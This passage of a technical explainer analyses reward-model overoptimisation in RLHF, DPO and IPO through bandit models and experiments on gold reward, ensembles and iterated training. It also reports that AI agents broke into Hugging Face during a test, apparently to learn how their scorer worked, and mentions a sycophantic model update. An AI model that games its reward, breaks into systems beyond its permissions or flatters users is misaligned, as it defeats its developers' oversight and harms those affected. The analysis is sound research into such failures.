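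The decline also appeared within single runs. Under weak penalties, the models often did best after a quarter of an epoch, while KL kept rising. Repeated passes over the data therefore can't be the cause of the decline. An epoch was about 720 steps and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so the best checkpoint came about 30 steps after warmup ended. The position of any one peak is uncertain, because a single win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about three percentage points and no configuration was repeated with a second random seed. The overall pattern is more certain, because it recurs across losses and model sizes, and DPO and SLiC showed it again with a Gemma model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

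Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size.

### How much of this the tree explains

The lack of a relationship between loss and win rate is the best evidence in these runs for the matrix argument. If the loss leaves most of the policy undetermined, two checkpoints with equal loss can behave very differently. But the matrix depends only on the data, so it is the same for IPO and DPO, for small and large models, and throughout training. It therefore can't explain why win rate declines less with IPO or why it peaks when it does.

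The tree also has no true reward, so it can't show quality rising and then falling. All its paths have the same length, while length clearly mattered in the Pythia runs. The implicit rewards of smaller models tracked answer length more closely, and a variant of DPO that corrects for length still overoptimised. Rafailov and colleagues give a second explanation in an appendix. They treat the model as estimating the reward still to come for each token choice, including tokens it never saw in training, and a small β gives more weight to the most optimistic estimates. This would link the decline to the penalty, but they don't test it separately. The tree is best read as showing that the problem can occur without the complications of language.

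A fall in the likelihood of preferred answers isn't a reliable sign of damage either. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble samples from π0. The average of ln(π/π0) over samples from π0 is −KL(π0‖π), which is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy, good or bad. In the Pythia runs, the win rate first rose as this average fell, then declined. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that for broad skills like following instructions, the model has to learn to spread probability away from the reference policy's most likely answers.

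The results in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) fit the same reasoning. DPO after fine-tuning on human answers moved the model's answers further from human ones in all four settings tested, while DPO without that fine-tuning moved them closer in three of the four.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the fall on test pairs as well. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured log-likelihoods for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's data. The gap between preferred and rejected answers grew by 14.45, but the log-likelihood of preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of unrelated answers by 27.55. Because probabilities sum to 1, outputs outside all three groups must have gained probability, much as in the tree.

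Razin and colleagues show that the result can be harmful. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and training to prefer one refusal to another cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations, the refusal rate rose instead. This is stronger evidence than the tree provides, because they measured the harm in the model's behaviour and it disappeared when they removed the suspected cause. They note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, which suggests that much displacement is harmless.

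If underdetermination caused the decline in win rates, fixing it should prevent the decline. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a term that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that doesn't. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only on the labelled answers. Computing it over all answers removes the freedom that Proposition 1 describes, and they approximate this by treating all unlabelled answers as one. At the optimum, every unlabelled answer then has the same ratio of new to old probability, the winner has a higher ratio, and the loser has a lower one. In a tree with one comparison, the preferred path must therefore become more likely, because some path has to gain and the winner gains most. Their method matched or beat DPO in their tests.

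Keeping preferred answers likely isn't enough, though. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that raising their likelihood did not consistently improve performance and could make it worse.

Pipano and colleagues come closest to a direct test on win rates. They replaced the KL term so that the penalty on a preferred answer strengthens as its probability falls, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries with β = 0.01. Of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under the new loss. They used GPT-4 to compare both models with the starting model.

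| Epochs | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

The new loss prevented the decline, as the underdetermination account predicts. But the win rate of the model trained with it stayed within about one percentage point of 50%, so the loss may have worked mainly by changing the model very little.

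## Language models trained on a simulated annotator

The largest of the simplified models replaces only the human annotators, whereas the bandits and the tree replace the language model with something small enough to calculate by hand. A fixed "gold" reward model labels the comparisons and supplies the true reward, as in the language-model test of IDS. The policy is a real language model trained with PPO, and the reward model is a neural network. Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022.

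### The original design

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments and 6 billion in a few. Its training started with supervised fine-tuning on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. The learned reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, and a tenth of these were held out.

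In each pair, the answer with the higher gold score always won. This departs from the Bradley–Terry model and removes the cause of failure in the three-arm bandit, because a worse answer can never win by luck. (Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier.)

They optimised against the learned reward with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. Only one set of PPO runs used a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is calculated as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

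One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest learned reward, 0.23, and its gold reward was 0.48. Of a hundred answers, a sentence about a tornado had the highest learned reward, 0.90, but its gold reward was −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

### Two fitted curves

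Gao and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. They measured optimisation by d = √KL. For best-of-n, the gold reward follows

R(d) = d·(α − β·d),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d).

Each method has its own fitted values of α and β. In both formulas, α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they are lost.

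As an illustration, take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 0.89 |
| 200 | 14.1 | out of reach | 0.60 |
| 400 | 20 | out of reach | 0.01 |

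The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but under the stated formula it is the value of d at the maximum.) Here the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 147 answers per prompt. Reaching 16 nats would take 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran n = 60,000 and found that it predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they expect it to fail there. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the formula then extrapolates much worse to high KL.

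The two methods use KL very differently. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO changes the policy a little at each step, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A developer therefore can't use the KL at which gold reward peaked under best-of-n as a limit for PPO. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO peaked somewhat higher.

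### What moves the peak

Larger reward models reduce overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depends on the reward model's size, while β falls roughly logarithmically as the parameter count grows. Small changes in β move the peak a lot because β appears in an exponent. In the illustration, cutting β from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from 55 to 181 nats and raises its height from 0.89 to 1.35.

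More comparisons also helped, although α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between learned and gold reward was also almost the same. The experiments compared only two policy sizes, so they provide weak evidence about much larger policies.

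The KL penalty did not measurably change the best gold reward available at a given KL. It raised the learned reward at that KL and made the run settle sooner, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping early would. The exact solution in the bandit helps explain this, because it has the highest learned reward of any policy with the same KL, and λ only sets that KL. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on PPO's settings.

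### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy that has to satisfy several of them should find fewer mistakes to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with open models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the learned reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same 46,000 comparisons with different random seeds.

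They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose the models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give another answer 1.5. Taking the mean ranks the first answer higher (2 to 1.5), but taking the lowest score ranks the second higher (1.5 to 1), as does subtracting half the variance from the mean (1.5 to 0).

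Human annotators often disagree, so Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random 25% of the labels reversed. With the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles raised the final gold score under best-of-n by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it. The two cautious rules did not lead to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Percentage gains in a reward are hard to interpret because they depend on where its zero lies. Win rates are easier to read, and they are more modest. Judged by the gold model, the variance rule's answers beat those chosen with a single reward model in these shares of comparisons:

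| | Clean labels | 25% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 57.2% | 58.2% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 63.0% |

Coste and colleagues found that, under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. This result favors ensembles more strongly than the win rates alone, because it shows that developers can prevent overoptimization while keeping most of the gains. Four or five models provided most of the benefit.

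A table of rewards would not have predicted all of these results. Five tables fitted to convergence on the unlucky three-arm dataset would all rank the biography first, because they share the one misleading comparison. They would differ only on arms missing from the data, whose entries would keep their random starting values. The five networks in the experiment also shared every reversed label, yet the ensemble still helped, so networks with different seeds must have generalised differently from the same wrong labels.

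### New comparisons after each round

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that, if α and β stay the same, k rounds each covering a distance of d/k would give a final gold reward β·d·ln k higher than a single round would. In the illustration, splitting the distance to the peak into four rounds would raise the gold reward from 0.89 to 2.12.

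In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and learned reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty (λ = 10,000). They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

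After the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and turned negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the fine-tuned policy. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

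Pooling gives the last reward model four times as much data as the first, so pooling's success doesn't show that fresh answers matter. The variant that used only the latest round's comparisons is a better test. It had the same amount of data as the first round but still avoided the collapse, so the source of the comparisons must have made a difference. That fits the four-arm example in which labellers never saw the answers that the policy later chose.

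When each round started from the previous round's policy, with an equal sample of comparisons from every round, the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. Results improved steadily but never matched those of a full restart, and the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

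The three-arm bandit suggests one reason. Once heavy optimisation has reduced the correct answer's probability to 0.057, even a perfect reward at λ = 1 raises it to only 0.14 if the penalty pulls towards that damaged policy. Restarting from the original reference policy gives 0.72. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumes that the rounds build on each other and that each stops early, so these runs do not test it directly, but they suggest that assuming constant α and β is risky once a round has optimised too heavily.

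### How the bandits compare

The peak appears in both kinds of model, and the held-out loss does not reliably predict it in either. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on clean labels. The one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise, while some with lower losses did.

More data also helps in both kinds of model. Aouad and colleagues measured this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The linear relationship matches their theoretical bound, which comes from a bandit whose arms have independent, normally distributed rewards. The best of m such arms is about √(2·ln m) standard deviations above the average.

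For the smallest reward model, the fit explains 99.2% of the variation, but a line in ln M explains 99.0%, so those data barely distinguish the two. For the largest reward model, the square root fits significantly better. They didn't train any policies either, but selected or reweighted answers from a fixed set of 8,192 per prompt.

The fitted formulas do not follow from the bandits. For small λ, the gain in true reward is about λ·Cov(r*, r̂) and the KL is about λ²·Var(r̂)/2, so in any bandit the gain starts out proportional to d, which matches the α term for best-of-n. With independent Gaussian error, the gain stays proportional to d however large d gets, so there is no β term. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

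Further along the curve, its shape depends on which arms the experimenter chose. In the three-arm example with a 2% chance of the biography, the KL cannot exceed 3.9 nats and the true reward levels off at zero, whereas both fitted curves fall without limit. With enough arms, the experimenter could reproduce either curve, but only by choosing the rewards to fit it. The logarithmic formula, which also fitted the DPO runs of Rafailov and colleagues, still lacks a derivation.

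The effect of model size is harder to explain with the bandit models. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to having too few comparisons for the number of quantities to learn. On a simple reading, a reward model with more parameters should then do worse on the same data, but Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models did better. This is presumably because a larger pretrained network better represents which answers are similar, whereas a table of rewards encodes no similarity between answers, whatever its size.

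### When the annotator is wrong

The gold model is itself a learned network, so if the learned reward copies one of its errors, the gold score can't reveal it. Suppose the gold model assigns a score of 2 to the long biography of the wrong person and 1 to the correct answer. A policy trained on a perfect copy of the gold model would learn to produce the biography, and the plot would show the gold reward rising to 2 with no later decline.

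A good result in this design need not be one that people would accept. On the question about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge". Coste and colleagues print an answer from a PPO policy trained with the variance rule that places Seattle's airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 13 miles south. Training with the ensemble did prevent the endless repetition that training with a single reward model had led to on the same prompt. Single answers don't show how common such errors are.

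Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and human intent as their main limitation, and add that correlation between reward models might keep the results from transferring. This correlation could also make large reward models look better than they are. The learned and gold models shared an architecture, so a 3-billion-parameter model may have done better than a small one partly because it was better at reproducing the gold model's quirks.

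The gold model can also make errors that the other model doesn't share. Heavy optimisation produces text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so its scores for that text are extrapolations. The collapse in those scores beyond 200 nats may therefore be larger or smaller than the decline people would see in the text.

Some evidence for the peak doesn't depend on a gold network. Stiennon and colleagues found the peak with human judges in 2020. In *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a LessWrong post, the true reward was whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct. A classifier picked the most promising of n solutions, and as n grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell. These results support the shape of the curve, but not the fitted formulas or the effect of model size. Aouad and colleagues leave testing their law with human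 preferences to future work.

Some shared errors would remain even if people replaced the gold model. Lambert notes that preference data can overweight sounding supportive or confident and underweight accuracy. Trial users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, so a gold model trained on their preferences would probably have scored it as an improvement.

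## Which parts of training the small models omit, and what changes when they are put back

Training language models on a simulated annotator restores nearly everything the bandits leave out, but all at once. So if the results differ from a bandit's, the cause could be the neural network, the optimiser or the number of prompts. The table describes the calculations in each small model, not the experiments that researchers ran alongside them.

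| Model | Many prompts | Shared features | Sequences | Learned reward | Policy-gradient training | Repeated data collection | Varied annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three arms, one unlucky comparison | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DPO and IPO bandits | No | No | No | Inside the policy | No | No | No |
| Four arms, two missing from the data | Two | Partly | No | One of two candidates | No | No | No |
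| Assumed reward error | No | No | In one theorem | No | No | No | No |
| Tree of short sequences | No | Yes | Yes | Inside the policy | No | No | No |
| Language models, simulated annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some studies | No |

All six rows also assume that the policy cannot affect its grader, but an agent with tools may be able to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

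Adding prompts changes little by itself. If every prompt has its own table of rewards, a large dataset is a collection of separate bandits. They share only the strength of the KL penalty, and a single strength may not suit all of them, as in the two-prompt version of the missing-data example. Prompts matter much more when a single network scores the answers to all of them.

### One comparison that informs many answers

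The simplest reward model with shared features is linear. It describes each answer a by a list of numbers φ(a) and scores it as r̂(a) = θ·φ(a), with the same weights θ for every answer. When answer i is preferred to answer j, a gradient step changes the score of any answer a in proportion to φ(a)·(φ(i) − φ(j)). One comparison can therefore change the score of every answer to every prompt, whereas in a tabular model it changes only the scores of i and j.

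Suppose the model scores answers by two features, correctness and length, with length equal to 0 for the two short answers and 1 for the biography. The true weights are 1 for correctness and 0 for length. Sharing weights across answers doesn't help if the model is trained on the unlucky dataset alone. Because the biography is the only long answer, the weight on length affects only the biography's score, as its table entry did, and goes to infinity.

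Now add 100 comparisons from other prompts, each between a long and a short answer of equal quality, and let each side win 50. With w for the weight on length and 1 for the weight on correctness, the loss is at its minimum when

50 − 100·σ(w) + σ(1 − w) = 0,

which gives w = 0.03. The biography now scores 0.97 below the correct answer, almost exactly the true gap, although it won the only comparison it took part in. Even four extra comparisons, split evenly, would bring w down to 0.61 and put the correct answer first.

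The same sharing can spread a bias. If labellers prefer the longer answer in 70 of the 100 comparisons, w rises to 0.87. An answer twice as long as the biography then scores 1.75 and outranks the correct answer, even if nobody has compared an answer of that length. A table would have left that answer's entry at its starting value. More comparisons by the same labellers would make the estimate of w more precise but would not remove the bias.

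So shared features help with errors from chance but can worsen errors from bias. They don't always help with chance either. In the four-arm example from 2023, two arms shared a parameter, so a single unlucky comparison raised both.

In a linear model, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features d, not on the number of possible answers. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* summarises bounds by Nika and colleagues (2024) on the loss from limited data. With n comparisons, the bounds are of order √(d/n) for RLHF and d/(βn) for DPO, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, both are 0.1 at β = 0.1, ignoring constants. At β = 0.01, the DPO bound rises to 1, while the RLHF bound stays at 0.1. If the true reward isn't linear in the features, RLHF has a further error that more data can't remove.

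### When the reward model or the policy is too small

A table can represent any reward and any policy. A network may not be able to, and then RLHF and DPO can give different results even with unlimited data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows this with three arms. Arms 1 and 2 have a true reward of 1 and arm 3 has 0, and the features of arm 3 are the average of the other two arms' features. The reference policy is uniform, and the policy is proportional to exp(θ·φ(a)), so for some number t the three arms have weights

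e^t, e^(−t) and 1.

This policy can favour arm 1 over arm 2 or the reverse, but arm 3, the bad arm, always lies between them, so the policy can't raise both good arms above it.

RLHF can find a good policy even when no policy of this form reproduces every reward gap. If the reward model is exact, then at β = 0.1 the best such policy picks one of the good arms (1 and 2) more than 99.9% of the time and earns a true reward of about 1. DPO instead fits the policy to all the reward gaps at once. Comparisons of arm 1 with arm 3 push the policy's parameter t up, those of arm 2 with arm 3 push it down by the same amount, and those of arm 1 with arm 2 pull it to zero. DPO stays at the uniform policy as a result, with a true reward of 0.67, for every β. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy doesn't always fix this kind of failure. The paper gives numerical evidence of another case in which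 DPO still falls short with a sampler designed for the purpose.

In the opposite case, the reward model scores only length and the policy is unrestricted. The Ramaphosa and Zuma answers are equally short, so they get the same score however often labellers compare them, and RLHF leaves the probability of each at 50%. Training with DPO at β = 1 raises the probability of the correct answer to 73%.

When the reward model and the policy are both too small, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. If the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy does implicitly, RLHF and DPO give the same result, and DPO with fresh comparisons can outperform both.

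The paper's experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with another GPT-2 Large trained for harmlessness as the true reward. The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They compared RLHF with DPO on fresh comparisons, and the results agreed with the theory when only the policy or only the reward model was weak. The experiments used small models and three random seeds, so they show that the effect can occur in a network but not how large it is in practice.

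The paper argues that a policy that is too small is the more common problem, because good answers are usually easier to recognise than to write. It also notes that Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters. Both points can hold if scoring answers is much easier than writing them, but the paper doesn't measure how much easier it is.

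### The path that training takes

The bandit analyses use the exact solution π0(a)·exp(λ·r̂(a))/Z directly. Real training updates the policy in small steps, which may never reach that solution and need not follow the curve it traces as λ grows.

A policy with one adjustable score per arm shows how large the difference can be. Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training changes the score of arm a at the rate

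π(a)·(r̂(a) − E[r̂]).

Along the exact curve, the corresponding rate is r̂(a) − E[r̂], without the factor π(a), which slows the growth of rare arms under the policy gradient. In the earlier three-arm example, the reference policy is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) and the learned reward is (1, 0, 3). On the exact curve, the biography's probability rises quickly from the start, and the true reward peaks at 0.61. When the policy gradient is followed in very small steps, the biography's probability hardly changes while the correct answer replaces the Zuma answer, and the true reward reaches 0.93 at a KL of 0.49 nats. The exact policy with the same KL has a higher learned reward (1.28 compared with 1.01) but a true reward of only 0.58.

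The true reward still collapses after peaking at about 18 units of training time. By about 31 units, it is back at 0.49 and falling fast. An inefficient optimiser therefore delays overoptimisation in this bandit and allows more progress first. A language model may not be protected in the same way because its answers share parameters, so rewarding common long answers could make a rare long one more likely.

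The same factor can make training very slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the learned reward over answers sampled from the policy. Its Theorem 1 covers language models that produce one token at a time, trained with exact gradients and very small steps. The time needed to raise the average of any reward, including the true one, by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the starting variance averaged over the training prompts. Low variance means that the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, so the gradient is close to zero. The proof also shows that the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

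Accuracy does not prevent this. Suppose the policy gives the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers 50% of the time each and almost never writes gibberish, and consider two reward models.

| | Ramaphosa | Zuma | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Time until Ramaphosa reaches 73% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.01 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 218 |
| Second model | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 2.2 |

The second model correctly orders the only pair that matters early on, and its gap for that pair is a hundred times as large. Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues generalises this example. For any starting policy with a separate score per answer, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it faster. They also prove that the best reward model for one policy can be poor for another, because the two policies produce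 different answers.

Rescaling the scores would not fix the first model if the scale came from a dataset that includes gibberish. But the second model is worse for long training because it scores gibberish highest, even though a developer who picked reward models by how quickly the policy improved would favour it. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory, and that training on a proxy sometimes did better than training on the true reward. This can happen when the number of steps is limited, and it doesn't mean that the proxy has the better optimum.

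### Forecasts made before training

If the exact solution described real runs, a developer could calculate the effect of a change to the reward model without training anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a rule of this kind. They sample answers from the current policy, score them with the old and new reward models, and predict that the average amount of a feature f, such as length, will change by

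κ·Cov(f, r̂_new − r̂_old),

with the covariance taken within each prompt and then averaged.

The rule follows from the exact solution, where κ equals 1/β. It also follows from a single small update that multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its advantage, but then κ depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, not on β. A correct direction supports both accounts, so distinguishing them requires measuring κ.

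The policy was a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues retrained its reward model in eight versions that raise or lower the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus a placebo version that leaves these rewards unchanged. They trained for 200 steps with each version from each of six starting policies, 54 runs in all, and fixed every forecast beforehand. In two of the eight versions, answers grew until many hit the length limit, so they excluded both versions under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecast predicted the same direction from all six starting policies for 20 of the 24 changes, and all 20 went in that direction. It explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length. A rival forecast, based on how much the score drops when a feature is deleted, explained less of it, 50%, mainly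 because it missed the change in length.

The rule also worked for three ordinary replacements of the reward model. With κ fixed from the first experiment, it predicted all seven directions correctly and explained 66% of the change.

The policy moved much less than the exact solution predicts, though. With β = 0.005, κ should have been 200, but the fitted values were between 41 and 49. Longer runs of 400 steps show that too little training time isn't the only cause. Raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 should have cut the final response to a quarter, but it fell only from 7.4 to 3.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that training contains a hidden extra penalty, as if β were about 0.0065 larger. In a later test, this fitted the results when features became more valuable but not when they became less valuable, so it is at best a partial explanation. The forecasts succeeded even though the policy stopped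 well short of the closed-form optimum, so they don't depend on reaching it.

They also used the rule to forecast overoptimisation, by replacing the feature with the gap between the learned reward and a gold reward from stronger models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on that gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. Under a second training algorithm, it went from 0.89 to −0.83. Similarly, in the three-arm bandit, the covariance with the true reward starts positive and turns negative as the policy changes. The early order lasted for the ordinary reward-model replacements, so the reversal isn't universal, but three replacements are weak evidence.

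Most of the features tested were already common in the starting policies' answers, which contained about 16 headers or bold phrases each and ended with a summary 39% of the time. Only resource lists were rare, at 3%. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about the very rare answers that cause the collapse in the small bandit models, where the policy gradient and the exact solution differ most.

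### When the policy helps to choose its own training data

Nearly all the small models use only one round of comparisons. Collecting more on the trained policy's own answers can cover answers the first round missed and make learning faster.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) calculates how much faster DPO converges with online sampling than with uniform sampling, in a bandit with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. When pairs are drawn uniformly, the largest error in the policy's implicit reward gaps after T steps is at most 0.588^T. The online method mixes uniform pairs with pairs that the current policy already separates widely, and its error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). To guarantee an error below one in a million, uniform sampling needs 27 steps and the online method needs 5.

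The extra pairs help because the sigmoid is flat where the reward gap is large, so ordinary gradients correct errors there slowly. Sampling those pairs more often cancels this effect. In a three-arm example with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1, uniform sampling is provably slower, so the difference in speed isn't just the result of a loose bound. But both methods eventually reach the same policy, because the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the gradients are exact. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues can guarantee only that the online method's error shrinks to about 14 times the noise.

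When no reward explains the preferences, the choice of pairs also affects the final policy. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. IPO's reward is an arm's average win rate, so if all three are equally common, B scores 0.66 and A only 0.51, even though A beats both of the others. If C almost never appears, A scores 0.505 and B 0.495. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed sampling method always ranks an arm that beats all others first. For any given set of preferences, some sampling method does, but finding it requires knowing the preferences.

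They then feed the policy back into its own training. In each round, a share s of the sampled answers comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy for the round is proportional to π^α·π0^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with the current policy. They solve IPO exactly at strength λ (they write β for the strength and λ for the share). The win rates are known exactly, so any failure must come from the loop and not from noisy labels.

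The first failure is oscillation. Take three arms that beat each other in a circle, each winning with probability 1/2 + a. The uniform policy reproduces itself from round to round, but a small departure from it grows if

α² + a²λ²s²/3 > 1.

With 75% win rates (a = 0.25) and all answers from the current policy, this happens when λ is above 6.9 with a fixed reference, when λ is above 3.0 with α = 0.9, and at any λ with α = 1. The policy keeps moving towards whichever arm beats the one it currently chooses most often. Chen and colleagues also prove that the loop converges for any preferences if α and λs are small enough. For this circle with a fixed reference, their condition guarantees convergence when λ is below 4.6. Drawing half the answers from the fixed source doubles all these thresholds on λ, except at α = 1, where the threshold stays at zero.

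The second failure occurs when the preferences are consistent. Chen and colleagues prove that if α = 1 and the arms have a strict order of the kind that Bradley–Terry rewards produce, the policy ends up always choosing the top arm. If α is below 1, it comes close when λs/(1 − α) is large. In the example of the two answers about the South African president, with a true gap of 1, each IPO round adds 0.23·λ to the log-odds of the correct answer, and the reference carries over a share α of what earlier rounds added. At λ = 1 and starting from 50%, the correct answer settles at 56% for α = 0, 91% for α = 0.9 and 99% for α = 0.95. With α = 1, it passes 99% after 20 rounds and keeps rising, though labellers still prefer it only 73% of the time.

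Whether this is harmful depends on the reward. Here the policy collapses onto the better answer and loses variety, but with a flawed reward the same mechanism causes overoptimisation. If r̂ stays the same and each round's KL penalty pulls towards the previous round's policy, T rounds at strength λ give exactly the same policy as one round at strength Tλ. In the three-arm example, four rounds at λ = 0.5 therefore lower the true reward to 0.30, as one round at λ = 2 does. Each round's penalty measures only the distance moved in that round, not the total distance from the original policy. New comparisons could correct r̂ in time, but only if the policy produces the biography often enough for labellers to reject it. In Wolf and colleagues' runs on language models, restarting each round from the original policy worked better than continuing from the previous one, which fits this account.

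Chen and colleagues tested their theorems on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers on several qualities. They used no language model, and instead repeated the update formula 3,000 times for 118 sets of four answers with circular preferences and 4,924 sets with consistent ones. Higher α or λs generally meant stronger oscillation in the circular sets and less variety in the consistent ones. The circular preferences come partly from the way the preferences were built, which picks a quality at random for each pair, so one comparison might be about helpfulness and the next about brevity. Real labellers who care about different things could produce circular preferences in the same way.

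### Annotators who want different things

All the models in the table treat disagreement between labellers as noise around a single true reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what a reward model learns when labellers have different preferences and the data don't record who made each comparison. They call such unrecorded influences hidden context.

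Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 units of utility from an answer that mentions the grant, while the other 80% find the information a small nuisance and lose 1 unit. An answer that doesn't mention the grant is worth 0 to everyone.

The average utility of mentioning the grant is 0.2·10 − 0.8·1 = 1.2, so it is the better answer on average. But if each user picks the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The learned reward is therefore higher for leaving it out, by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

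| λ | Probability of mentioning the grant | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.07 |
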